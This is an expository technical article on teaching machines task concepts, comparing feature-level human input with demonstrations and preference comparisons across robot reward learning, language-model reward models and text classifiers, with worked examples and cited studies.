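# Teaching Machines Task Concepts Directly: Feature-Level Input Compared with Demonstrations and Preferences

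## Features, rewards and the kinds of human input

People can teach machines tasks in several ways. In a demonstration, one of the oldest, a person carries out the task or guides the machine through it, and a learning program infers what the person was trying to achieve. In a preference comparison, which developers of language models rely on heavily, a person picks the better of two attempts. Both are called behaviour-level feedback because they concern a whole piece of behaviour. Feature-level input concerns a single aspect of the situation. A person can say what that aspect is, how strongly a situation shows it, or whether it matters at all. Researchers have tried feature-level input on robot arms, classifiers (programs that sort texts or images into classes) and language models, mostly in the hope of saving human time and getting fewer bad surprises when conditions change.

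### A mug, a laptop and a reward

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug across a desk with an open laptop on it. The robot's owner wants the mug to stay upright and away from the laptop. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) used a task like this on a seven-joint arm in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*.

The *state* describes the scene at one moment. In that experiment it consisted of 27 numbers for the positions of the joints and objects, together with the orientation of the robot's hand. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the movement to its end.

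A *feature* is a measurable aspect of a situation that may matter to the task. Bobu and colleagues defined the laptop feature as max(0.3 − d, 0), where d is the horizontal distance in metres between the hand and the laptop's centre. It is zero when the hand is at least 0.3 metres away and rises to 0.3 when the hand is directly over the centre. A second feature measures the mug's tilt and is zero when the mug is upright. A *concept* is a feature that people recognise and can usually name, such as "upright". The angle of the arm's fourth joint is just as measurable, but hardly anyone outside a robotics laboratory would think to care about it.

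A *reward function* gives each state or trajectory a score for how well it meets what the person wants. The simplest common form is a weighted sum:

R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

Here τ is a trajectory, Φ(τ) is the list of its feature totals (each feature added up over all the states in the trajectory), and θ is a list of weights. Suppose the weights are −2 for closeness to the laptop and −1 for tilt. Route A swings around the laptop and tips the mug a little, with totals of 0.5 for closeness and 1.0 for tilt, so its reward is −2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.0 = −2. Route B goes straight over the keyboard with the mug level. Its totals are 1.5 and 0, so its reward is −3, one point worse than route A's. An owner who minded tilt more, with the two weights swapped, would score route A at −2.5 and route B at −1.5, and so prefer route B.

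The formula has two unknowns, the set of features (Φ) and the weight on each one (θ), and much of the difference between teaching methods is in which of them the human input determines. Once Φ is fixed, θ is a handful of numbers that the learner can estimate from little evidence. A gap in Φ is a much worse problem. If Φ includes tilt and height above the table but nothing about the laptop, no choice of weights can express the wish to avoid the laptop as such. Bobu and colleagues point out that a more flexible function of the features doesn't solve this, so a neural network given the wrong features has the same limitation as a weighted sum.

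Engineers traditionally wrote the list of features by hand, which for most real tasks means leaving something out. The usual alternative is to give a neural network the raw state and let it form its own features, but it must then learn both the features and the reward from the same human input.

### Demonstrations

To learn from a demonstration, a program needs some assumption about how a person's movements relate to what the person wants. Perfect optimality is too strong, since people wobble and take detours. The standard assumption is the *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model: better trajectories are more probable, and worse ones remain possible. In symbols,

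P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′)),

where exp(x) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ the person could have chosen. The number β expresses how reliably the person picks good trajectories. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best trajectory takes nearly all the probability. With β = 1 the model reduces to P(τ) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that route A, one point better than route B, is about 2.7 times as likely.

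Inferring a reward function from demonstrations goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The version that most later work builds on comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given a list of features, it finds the weights as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over all the demonstrations.
2. Guess some weights, and work out the average feature totals that the noisily rational model predicts under that guess.
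3. Subtract the predicted totals from the demonstrated ones, and move each weight a small step in the direction of the difference.
4. Repeat until the two sets of totals agree.

If the owner's demonstrations average 0.5 on closeness to the laptop and the trajectories predicted from the current weights average 1.5, the difference is −1. A step size of 0.1 then lowers the closeness weight by 0.1. This increases the penalty for being close to the laptop, so the next predicted trajectories stay further from it. An arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, so the program estimates the prediction in step 2 from a sample of them.

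Many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the demonstrated feature totals. The maximum entropy method selects the one with the highest entropy, which favors no trajectory more than matching the totals requires. If the person's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a learner that matches the totals does as well as the demonstrator under that reward, even if it has found different weights.

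Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns. For 53% of the trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared at least 90% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 43% when predicting the fastest route. The researchers supplied all 22 features and used the drivers' behaviour only to set the weights. This approach suits road networks, where it is fairly obvious what drivers might care about, better than a kitchen or an office desk, where the relevant features are less obvious.

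### Preference comparisons

A comparison uses the same model of the person with a much shorter menu. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a wide range of human input fits one pattern, a noisily rational choice from some set of options. In a demonstration the set is every possible trajectory. In a comparison it is the two on display, and the formula shrinks to what statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

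P(A preferred to B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))].

For the two routes above, with rewards of −2 and −3 and β = 1, this gives a probability of 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050), or about 0.73, that the owner picks route A. With β = 3, the probability rises to about 0.95. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, so adding ten points to both would not change the probability.

To learn the reward, the program uses the formula in reverse, adjusting the reward until the choices people made become probable. If we ignore the noise, preferring A to B means that −θ₁ + θ₂ is at least zero, because A has 1.0 less closeness and 1.0 more tilt. A unit of closeness to the laptop must therefore be at least as bad as a unit of tilt. Jeon and colleagues describe this geometrically: a comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half. If both routes had tilted the mug equally, the choice would have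 given no information about tilt.

A demonstration usually rules out more possible reward functions than a comparison does, because the person chose it over every alternative, so some methods start with demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes demonstrations as coarse, high-level information and comparisons as a way to home in on isolated parts of the reward. It proves that, under the noisily rational model, collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons based on them yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

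All of this depends on the model of the person. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that this model is too simple, in particular because it treats human feedback as unbiased. For example, an owner who judges videos from a camera angle that hides the mug's tilt will make the same mistake every time, which no value of β can describe.

### Input about a single feature

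Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and made the same distinction between feedback on instances of behaviour and feedback on features. A person gives the first kind by scoring one of a household robot's actions from 1 to 5, and the second by telling the robot that the yellow tablecloth is for summer. Feature-level input takes at least five forms, which differ in what the person must do and what the machine must already have.

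| Form | What the person does | What the machine must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing a feature | Moves the arm through states in which the feature steadily falls, for instance from above the laptop outwards | Sensor readings that contain the feature in some form, and a way to record the movement |
| Answering a question about it | Replies about one feature at a time: whether it matters, or which of two states shows more of it | A candidate feature, and a way to present it that the person understands |
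| Marking it as relevant | Picks out the parts of the input that bear on the task, such as the laptop in a camera image or a keyword in a text | An input that divides into parts a person can recognise |
| Naming it | Supplies a word such as "upright" and, where necessary, says which examples it fits | A learned link between the word and the input, or enough labelled examples to build one |
| Defining it in words | Writes down what counts as upright and what does not | A language model that can apply the definition to new cases |

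Some of these forms of input give information about the reward's features, Φ, but not their weights, θ. A feature trace orders states, and a program can fit a neural network to that ordering to add a feature to Φ. In Bobu and colleagues' experiments, the robot still needed demonstrations, or pushes on its arm while it moved, to learn how much the new feature counted. A relevance mark shortens the list of candidate features but doesn't set their weights. Names are used in concept bottleneck models, which compute their answers from named concepts alone. A written definition is sometimes the starting point for a steering vector, a direction added to a language model's internal activations. A full sentence can give information about both features and weights. For example, "stay well away from the laptop, even if the mug tips slightly" mentions two features and ranks them.

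Language has its own drawback, however, because a reward function scores trajectories, not sentences. Jeon and colleagues therefore require a grounding step, which maps each sentence to the set of robot behaviours that would satisfy it. If that mapping is wrong, the error enters the reward as if it were what the person wanted.

### Measures of success

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) say that a robot's representation of a task should contain everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and require as little human time and effort as possible. These requirements lead to three practical measures, which also apply to classifiers and language models.

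- **Human effort:** the number of inputs a person gives and the time they take.
- **Accuracy on new situations:** whether the learned reward or classifier still works when, say, the laptop has moved to the other end of the desk. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues tested their learned features on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from anything the teacher had shown.
- **Behaviour when the input is wrong or incomplete:** what happens after a sloppy trace, a misunderstood question or a feature that nobody thought to mention.

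More human input can make a learner worse if it lacks a feature that the task depends on. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes an experiment in which 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and then ten preference comparisons for a task that depended on three features. A learner that knew only two of the features got worse as the comparisons came in, because it treated every answer as evidence about those two, including answers that were about the missing one.

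Effort is the hardest of the three to compare fairly, because one trace, one comparison and one sentence are not equal units. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, measured effort with 144 participants, half of whom worked on a simulated lunar lander and half on image captions. In the lander task, choosing between two videos took longer than flying a demonstration, and people were less confident in their choices. In the caption task, some trials asked people to mark the parts of a picture that best justified a caption, which is close to marking relevance. These trials were the slowest of the four kinds, and participants rated them the most mentally demanding. The survey by Metz and colleagues, however, put demonstrations and descriptions among the more taxing kinds of feedback. The findings on demonstrations probably differ because of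 the task, since a lander with four controls is far easier to demonstrate on than an arm with seven joints.

Comparing kinds of input at equal counts can therefore mislead. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained simulated robots and vehicles on six kinds of feedback, with 10,000 items of each. Descriptions, which score a group of similar situations, and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best in a swimming task. But a program generated all the feedback from the true reward, so nobody had to score a group of situations, which people may well find harder than picking one of two videos.

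The number of recorded states is also an incomplete measure of human effort. When Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues compared traces with demonstrations, they deliberately gave the demonstrations more data, an average of 61 states each against 31 per trace. This is a fair way to compare the algorithms, but it does not account for the thought a person puts into choosing where a trace should begin.

Timing people directly is better. For text classifiers, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) separately timed how long people took to judge a single word and a whole document in *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*. The *INQUIRE* algorithm (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) chooses among demonstrations, preferences and corrections by expected information, and lets the designer set how much effort each is assumed to take.

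## What demonstrations and preference comparisons leave ambiguous

Different reward functions can predict the same behaviour, so several often fit the same demonstrations or comparisons. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Demonstrations cannot distinguish two reward functions that lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, and comparisons cannot distinguish two that rank all trajectories identically.

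Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which route is best, and neither does adding a bonus for entering a state if leaving it brings a penalty that cancels the bonus after discounting. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as a problem only if two rewards that fit the data would give different results in the intended use. A robot that works only in the scene where its owner taught it may do well with the wrong reward, but a change of scene can expose the mistake.

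### Two features that move together

Suppose books surround the laptop on the table, so the arm can move away from the laptop only by rising over them. Its distance from the laptop and its height above the table then increase and decrease together. Let these be the two features, with positive weights rewarding greater distance or height. An owner who cares only about distance has weights θ = (1, 0), and one who cares only about height has θ = (0, 1).

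Suppose the arm has three possible routes, with feature totals of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Their rewards are 1, 2 and 3 under both θ = (1, 0) and θ = (0, 1), so the noisily rational model with β = 1 gives the routes probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 in both cases. Each demonstration is equally likely under the two rewards, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The same is true of any pair of weights that add up to 1, including (3, −2), which penalises height.

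Under this model, routes that nobody took are also evidence if the learner knows they were available. Suppose the books leave room for a far, low route (3, 1) and a near, high one (1, 3), and the owner still always takes (3, 3). The learner has some reason to think both features matter. But the evidence still doesn't favor either single-feature reward over the other, because each gives a high score to one of the untaken routes and a low score to the other.

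To separate the two rewards, the owner has to demonstrate in a scene where the two features favour different routes. For example, the owner could clear away the books and place obstacles that leave only the far, low route and the near, high route. An owner who cares about distance takes the far, low route with probability 0.88, and an owner who cares about height takes it with probability 0.12. One demonstration of that route favours distance by about 7 to 1, and two favour it by about 55 to 1. Without these demonstrations, a robot that had inferred the height reward might lift the mug and carry it straight over the keyboard.

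Robots that imitate demonstrations directly, without inferring a reward, have the same difficulty. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a real arm using π0, a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They filmed all the demonstrations of one task from one viewpoint and all those of a second task from another. When they gave the robot the instruction for the second task with the camera at the first viewpoint, it carried out the first task. Its success rate on such swapped pairings was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the rate to 0.75.

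More variety helps only if it breaks the correlation. In a simulated version, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and a smaller model's success on new combinations fell to zero. A large dataset did not prevent the problem either. They also tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection.

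### What one comparison can tell

A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit of information. Telling 1,000 candidate reward functions apart takes at least ten comparisons, even if the person never makes a mistake.

Most comparisons carry less than a bit. The limit is the entropy of the answer,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the learner gives to one of the two answers. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.84 when p is 0.73 and about 0.29 when p is 0.95. Part of it may also be noise. If the owner is indifferent and picks at random, p is 0.5, but the choice does nothing to single out one feature as the important one.

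Correlated features make comparisons ambiguous too. If the owner prefers the route with totals (3, 3) to the one with (1, 1), both single-feature rewards predict that choice with probability 0.88, so it doesn't help distinguish them. If two routes differ in distance, height, tilt and speed, the owner's choice gives only one inequality about a weighted sum of four differences. Distance alone may have decided the choice, or tilt may have outweighed the other three. A pair that differs only in tilt would show the effect of tilt much more clearly, but an engineer who can construct that pair already knows that tilt might matter.

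Language models have this problem with features such as the length of an answer. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) separate core features, which people's preferences depend on, from spurious ones, which correlate with those preferences in the training data but are not part of what people want. They study direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward function. A spurious correlation can arise either because the preferred answers have more of the spurious feature on average or because that feature varies along with a core feature. Both patterns come from the source of the comparisons, so collecting more comparisons from the same source does not remove them.

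Their remedy is to add *ties*, pairs of answers that match on the core features and differ on a spurious one, with the winner picked at random. A tie has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally, so Moya and colleagues select the ties they predict will help most. In the simplest version, these are the ties with the largest gap between the two scores. Targeted selection reduced reliance on spurious features about as much as random selection did, using fewer ties. However, they make each tie by applying a known edit that changes the spurious feature and leaves the rest roughly alone, so even these comparisons depend on someone having already identified the feature.

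### Accurate rewards that produce bad behaviour

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give early evidence of how much damage this can do. Causal confusion means treating something that merely accompanies success as a cause of it. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, so they could generate the comparisons automatically and check the outcome. In the three main tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

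For each task, they trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons. They then trained the robot with reinforcement learning, in which it practises by trial and error until it scores highly. The network supplied the scores.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new comparisons | Success after practising on the learned reward | Success after practising on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
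| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour, so poor training did not cause it. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward but −27 under the true one. The robot trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

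In the reaching data, high speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding data, nearly every movement approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth. That difference keeps decreasing after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

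Tien and colleagues then removed distractor features, such as joint angles and speeds that did not affect the true reward. This greatly improved performance on the reaching task, where performance fell almost linearly with the number of distractors that remained. It did not help with the feeding task, where the network had learned the wrong relationship between reward and a feature that did matter.

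Noise in the comparisons lowered success, while the learned reward's validation accuracy stayed high. The tests covered several kinds of noise, including a simulated person who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. One reward with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that had learned from less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

Hiding relevant information did the most harm. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network received information about the food. Without that information, it succeeded 4% of the time, bringing the spoon to the mouth but spilling the food. A robot with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the missing information had impaired reward learning rather than the robot's ability to perform the movement.

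In the scratching task, more comparisons, a larger network, perfect answers and the removal of distractors all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. The network already had all the low-level measurements it needed, but performance rose sharply only when the researchers added a single feature indicating whether a scratch had occurred. This is probably the study's best argument for feature-level input, although a program supplied the feature, so no person had to teach it.

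Preference learning did recover a reasonable reward in one additional task, making a simulated two-legged runner go fast. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned reward ranked behaviours roughly as the true one did. That reward depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

Even an accurate learned reward can lead to bad behaviour, because practice takes the robot into situations that were rare in the training data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A sufficiently low test error guarantees good behaviour, but for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward with that error can lead to behaviour far worse than the best available. They also show that similar problems persist when training discourages large departures from earlier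 behaviour, as it commonly does for language models.

### Looking for the rare counterexample

If the correlated features don't occur together in a few of the recorded attempts, a learner can look for those attempts first. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks to test this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. "Offline" means the learner must choose its questions from a fixed set of recordings. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Agents that walk straight to the goal and stop there always end with still water, so a reward function that confuses still water with reaching the goal rewards standing still anywhere. In the other three tasks, a spurious cue, such as the goal's usual position or a key's usual colour, holds in 90% of the training scenes.

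Their remedy, IMPEC, works as follows:

1. Pick the recording whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network.
2. Ask the person to compare it with recordings already in a ranked list until its place is clear.
3. Work out from that place how it compares with every other recording in the list, and train on all those pairs.

Placing the new recording in a list of 100 takes about seven error-free answers, which give the learner up to 100 labelled pairs to train on.

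With the same number of questions, IMPEC had a higher average score than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks. The gap was large in a task with lava to avoid (17.7 against 8.7) and small in the key-fetching task (11.5 against 10.6). Every method did badly at finding the right door. The averages differ mainly because IMPEC settled on the spurious goal in fewer runs. There were five runs per task, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. They also warn that the method may be sensitive to mistaken answers, since each mistake would affect many pairs. If still water and the goal coincided in all the recordings, IMPEC could not separate the two with any order of questions.

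### Whether larger reward models grow out of it

The networks in Tien and colleagues' experiments were tiny by current standards. A *reward model* for a language model is usually another language model, trained on comparisons to score answers. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of forum answers, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. Larger models and those trained on more data relied less on length and formatting, but their choices still followed these features more closely than the human votes did.

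The training process helps explain the improvement. Very early on, the models correctly judged 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy on the second group rose slowly while accuracy on the first held steady. Larger models and more data helped here because the forums contained many counterexamples to the rule that longer is better.

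*BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for biases in language models that judge answers, also found fewer biases in the larger Qwen2.5 models. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and found biases related to length, overconfidence and flattery of the user. When a correct answer began with doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) tested 18 judges and reward models for 12 kinds of bias and also found significant biases.

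Correcting a known bias can create others. In Fein and colleagues' tests, an older model favoured long answers to school mathematics problems. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove that tendency, penalised length so much that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also describes how suppressing one spurious feature can shift optimisation pressure to others that correlate with it. For length, the most likely substitutes are flattery and expressed confidence.

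Larger reward models therefore learn fewer spurious features, at least up to the 72 billion parameters these studies cover, but they still learn some. Fein and colleagues' largest models had only 8 billion parameters, so their results provide little evidence about models near 72 billion.

### The case for judging and showing

Behaviour-level feedback still has advantages that feature-level input can't easily match. People can show or judge many things that they can't put into words. An owner may recognise a clumsy handover at once without being able to say what made it clumsy. Behaviour-level feedback also doesn't require anyone to list features, so a network that learns from raw observations can in principle pick up one that no engineer thought of.

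Preference data can also take very little effort to collect. WorldPM was trained on votes that forum users cast without meaning to train a reward model, and there is no comparable supply of statements about which features matter. Tien and colleagues note that comparisons are often easier to give than demonstrations because they don't require skill at the task, though people in the lander experiment described earlier took longer to give comparisons than demonstrations. The ambiguity may also never matter, because if distance and height vary together wherever the robot works, learning the wrong one does its owner no harm.

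Choosing better questions further reduces the amount of human feedback needed. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared ways of choosing pairs in a simulation with 100 items, each with a hidden true value. The usual method draws pairs at random and fits the Bradley–Terry model. Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, is based on chess tournaments. It pairs the items at random in the first round, then uses the results so far to choose the most informative pairs for the next round, and stops when no informative pairs remain. It scores how informative a pair is as p(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that one item wins. An even match scores 0.25, and a match with a 95% favourite scores about 0.05.

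With around 550 comparisons, Swiss InfoGain recovered the true values better than random pairs did. It also did better than two methods that used all 4,950 possible pairs and reached a correlation of about 0.96 with the true values. When Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos allowed more comparisons, Swiss InfoGain stopped by itself after fewer than 2,500 on average, while random pairs needed more than 17,500 to overtake it. They estimate that Swiss InfoGain needed about 86% fewer comparisons.

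That figure is probably optimistic for real projects. With 17,500 comparisons among 100 items, the random method asks about each pair three or four times on average, and few developers would pay for that many comparisons. The answers came from a formula, and the adaptive method has to wait for one round's answers before choosing the next round's pairs. More importantly, the simulation scored fixed items and had no features. A perfect ranking of 100 routes on the crowded desk would still not reveal whether the owner cared about distance or height.

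A rule for choosing comparisons can do better if it takes features into account. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume a weighted-sum reward and apply optimal experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the most informative measurements. For each pair of trajectories, the algorithm takes the difference in feature totals, x, and adds xxᵀ to a matrix that records which directions it has already measured. Comparing (3, 3) with (1, 1) gives x = (2, 2). Even a thousand such pairs add nothing in the direction (1, −1), which separates distance from height. Comparing (3, 1) with (1, 3) gives x = (2, −2), which lies exactly in that direction, so a rule that favors the least-measured direction would select this pair next. In their experiments, the method was competitive with learning from the true reward and needed only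 a small number of comparisons.

This works only if both features are already on the list and the robot can produce a pair of trajectories that separates them. Otherwise, the robot needs another source of information. Some robots detect which features their demonstrations left unsettled and ask about them, while a method called Masked IRL uses a language instruction to settle them.

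## Telling a classifier which features matter

Suppose an office wants a program to flag emails as bills. The right rule is that an email is a bill if it has an attachment, mentions a sum of money and comes from outside the office. The program describes each email by 50 yes/no features, including these three. It starts with only the information that a bill must have three specific features, but not which three, so there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible rules.

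Picking out one of 19,600 possibilities takes log₂ 19,600 ≈ 14.3 bits. Like a comparison, a label ("bill" or "not a bill") carries at most one bit, so the program needs at least 15 labels. Labels on random emails carry less information. If each feature is present in half of the emails, independently of the others, only one email in eight is a bill, so a label carries at most 0.54 bits and the program needs at least 27 labels.

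If the office manager says that the attachment is one of the three features, 1,176 rules remain, and identifying the right one takes another 10.2 bits. The statement is worth about four of the most informative labels. Naming all three features leaves a single rule. If the manager names a wrong feature, such as arrival on a weekday, 1,176 rules also remain, but all of them are wrong. A program that treats the statement as certain can then never find the right rule, however many labels it gets.

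Suppose the program gives the manager's statement a 90% chance of being right and spreads the other 10% over the 18,424 rules that lack the named feature. If the manager was right, the labels must supply 10.4 bits, slightly more than the 10.2 needed with full trust. If the manager was wrong, they must supply 17.5 bits, compared with 14.3 without the statement, but the program can still find the right rule, which full trust would have ruled out.

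### Correcting a mistake with one feature

It is often easier to say why a particular answer is wrong than to state a general rule. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, built a theory of teaching on such corrections. In their example, a program learns to sort animals into classes such as mammal, bird and fish:

1. A new animal arrives, a seahorse.
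2. The program predicts "mammal" and supports this with an animal it has already seen, a horse.
3. If the prediction is right, the teacher does nothing.
4. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class, fish, and one feature that distinguishes the two animals: the seahorse lives in water.

The program keeps a list of rules, each built around one animal it has seen. After this mistake, the horse's rule gains the condition "does not live in water". When an animal fits none of the rules, the program predicts the class of the first animal it saw. If that prediction is wrong, it starts a new rule from the feature the teacher supplies.

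Living in water separates bony fish from land mammals but not all fish from all mammals, and the theory requires only the first kind of separation. It assumes that the animals fall into m groups, such as these two, and that all members of a group belong to the same class. For any two groups from different classes, at least one feature must be true of every animal in one group and of none in the other, and the teacher must always name such a feature. The program doesn't need to be given the groups.

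Under these assumptions, the algorithm makes at most m² mistakes, where m is the number of groups, however long it runs. This is because every mistake adds exactly one condition to the list, which never has more than one rule per group or more than m conditions per rule. With ten groups, the limit is 100 mistakes, regardless of the number of features. A variant for yes/no classes makes at most m(k + 1) mistakes, where m is now the number of alternative combinations of k features that each define the class. The office's rule has one combination of three features, so its limit is four mistakes.

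Four mistakes may still mean a lot of work, because the teacher has to check every prediction to catch them. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), which published the paper, objected that the method seems to leave all the work of building the model to the user. The paper's small experiment supports this. It used 101 animals with 21 features, and a simulated teacher that picked a distinguishing feature at random. In the run that Dasgupta and colleagues show, the program made 14 mistakes, and its final rules contained 14 conditions. The teacher supplied all of these conditions, and the program only arranged them. The method is still useful to people who can explain individual cases but couldn't write out the full set of rules.

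### When the teacher is wrong

The m² limit assumes a perfect teacher and animals that fit the groups. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows for exceptions, which are examples where the teacher's label or feature may not fit the groups. Some are errors, and others are awkward cases such as the platypus. Giving every exception its own group doesn't work well, because other groups may then have to split so that single features can still separate them. In one case from the paper, a single group turns into more groups than there are features.

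Their algorithm adds a condition to a rule only after enough mistakes have pointed to the same feature, and it deletes rules that grow too long. Sabato (2022) found in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* that deleting long rules is enough, without waiting for repeated mistakes. If there are m groups, a sound rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, one to distinguish its group from each of the others, so an exception must have contributed to any rule that reaches m conditions.

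With k exceptions, the simpler algorithm makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. For ten groups, that is 90 mistakes with no exceptions and 140 with five. The earlier algorithm's limit for five exceptions is 915 mistakes if all five could point to the same misleading feature. Each exception can still lead to up to ten more mistakes, so a bad explanation can do more harm than the single mistake it was meant to correct.

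A newer analysis suggests that this sensitivity is partly inherent in the richer feedback. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) dropped the assumption about groups and considered any set of possible teachers. They constructed a problem that a program can learn from feature feedback with at most one mistake, but with no finite limit on mistakes if it learns from labels alone.

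They also proved a negative result about imperfect teachers. With labels alone, any problem that can be learned from a perfect teacher with a finite limit on mistakes can also be learned from an imperfect one, with an excess error rate that approaches zero. With feature feedback, this holds for some sets of teachers but not in general, so a method that performs well with a perfect teacher may not perform well with an imperfect one.

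### Words, phrases and sentences

Well before this theory, researchers had timed people teaching text classifiers in similar ways. Text suits the approach because its features are words, which people can judge without training. The four studies below, from 2006 to 2018, used linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and start with no information about English. A current language model already associates "puck" with hockey, so simple word lists would probably help much less.

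In the 2006 study by Raghavan and colleagues, people took 2.8 seconds on average to judge whether a word was relevant to a topic and 14.3 seconds to classify a document. The participants identified 65% of the 20 most informative words for each topic, while a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents found 38%. One participant couldn't reliably tell news about company earnings from news about acquisitions, but picked out 14 of the 20 useful words. Another missed "ct" and realised it stood for "cents" only when they read the documents.

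Raghavan and colleagues then used these judgements to simulate a program that asks about ten words along with each document. The program multiplied the counts of the words marked relevant by ten and kept the other words in case people had missed relevant ones. Success was measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the right documents and few wrong ones. When the task was to tell posts about cars from posts about motorcycles, the word judgements raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.60 with seven labelled documents, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 with 22.

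These comparisons leave out the time spent on the words. At the measured speeds, seven documents and 50 words take about four minutes, while 22 documents alone take a little over five. On four of the five topics that people had judged, the 22 documents gave a higher F1 than the seven documents with words. The exception was news about Hurricane Mitch, where the 22 documents gave an F1 of 0.08 and the seven documents with words gave 0.60. The collection also covered Hurricane George, and most words about storms and damage fit both hurricanes. "Mitch" appears in 42% of the reports on Hurricane Mitch and in none of those on Hurricane George. A person can immediately identify the name as useful, but a program with few examples has little basis for singling it out.

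Druck, Mann and McCallum (2008), in *Learning from Labeled Features using Generalized Expectation Criteria*, did without labelled documents altogether. Their users assigned words to classes, for example "puck" to hockey. The program took this to mean that about 90% of the documents containing "puck" are about hockey, and looked for a classifier that would agree with this on a large set of unlabelled documents. It chose the weights θ to maximise

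−Σₖ D(p̂ₖ ‖ pₖ) − Σⱼ θⱼ² / 2σ².

Here p̂ₖ is the assumed split between classes, such as 0.9 and 0.1, among documents that contain the labelled word k, and pₖ is the average split that the classifier predicts for the same documents. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two splits agree and grows as they differ more. The last term, in which σ is a constant, penalises large weights. It squares each weight, so a weight of 1 on both "puck" and "goal" adds half as much to the penalty as a weight of 2 on "puck" alone. If the two words often occur together, the classifier therefore gives some weight to "goal", even though nobody labelled it.

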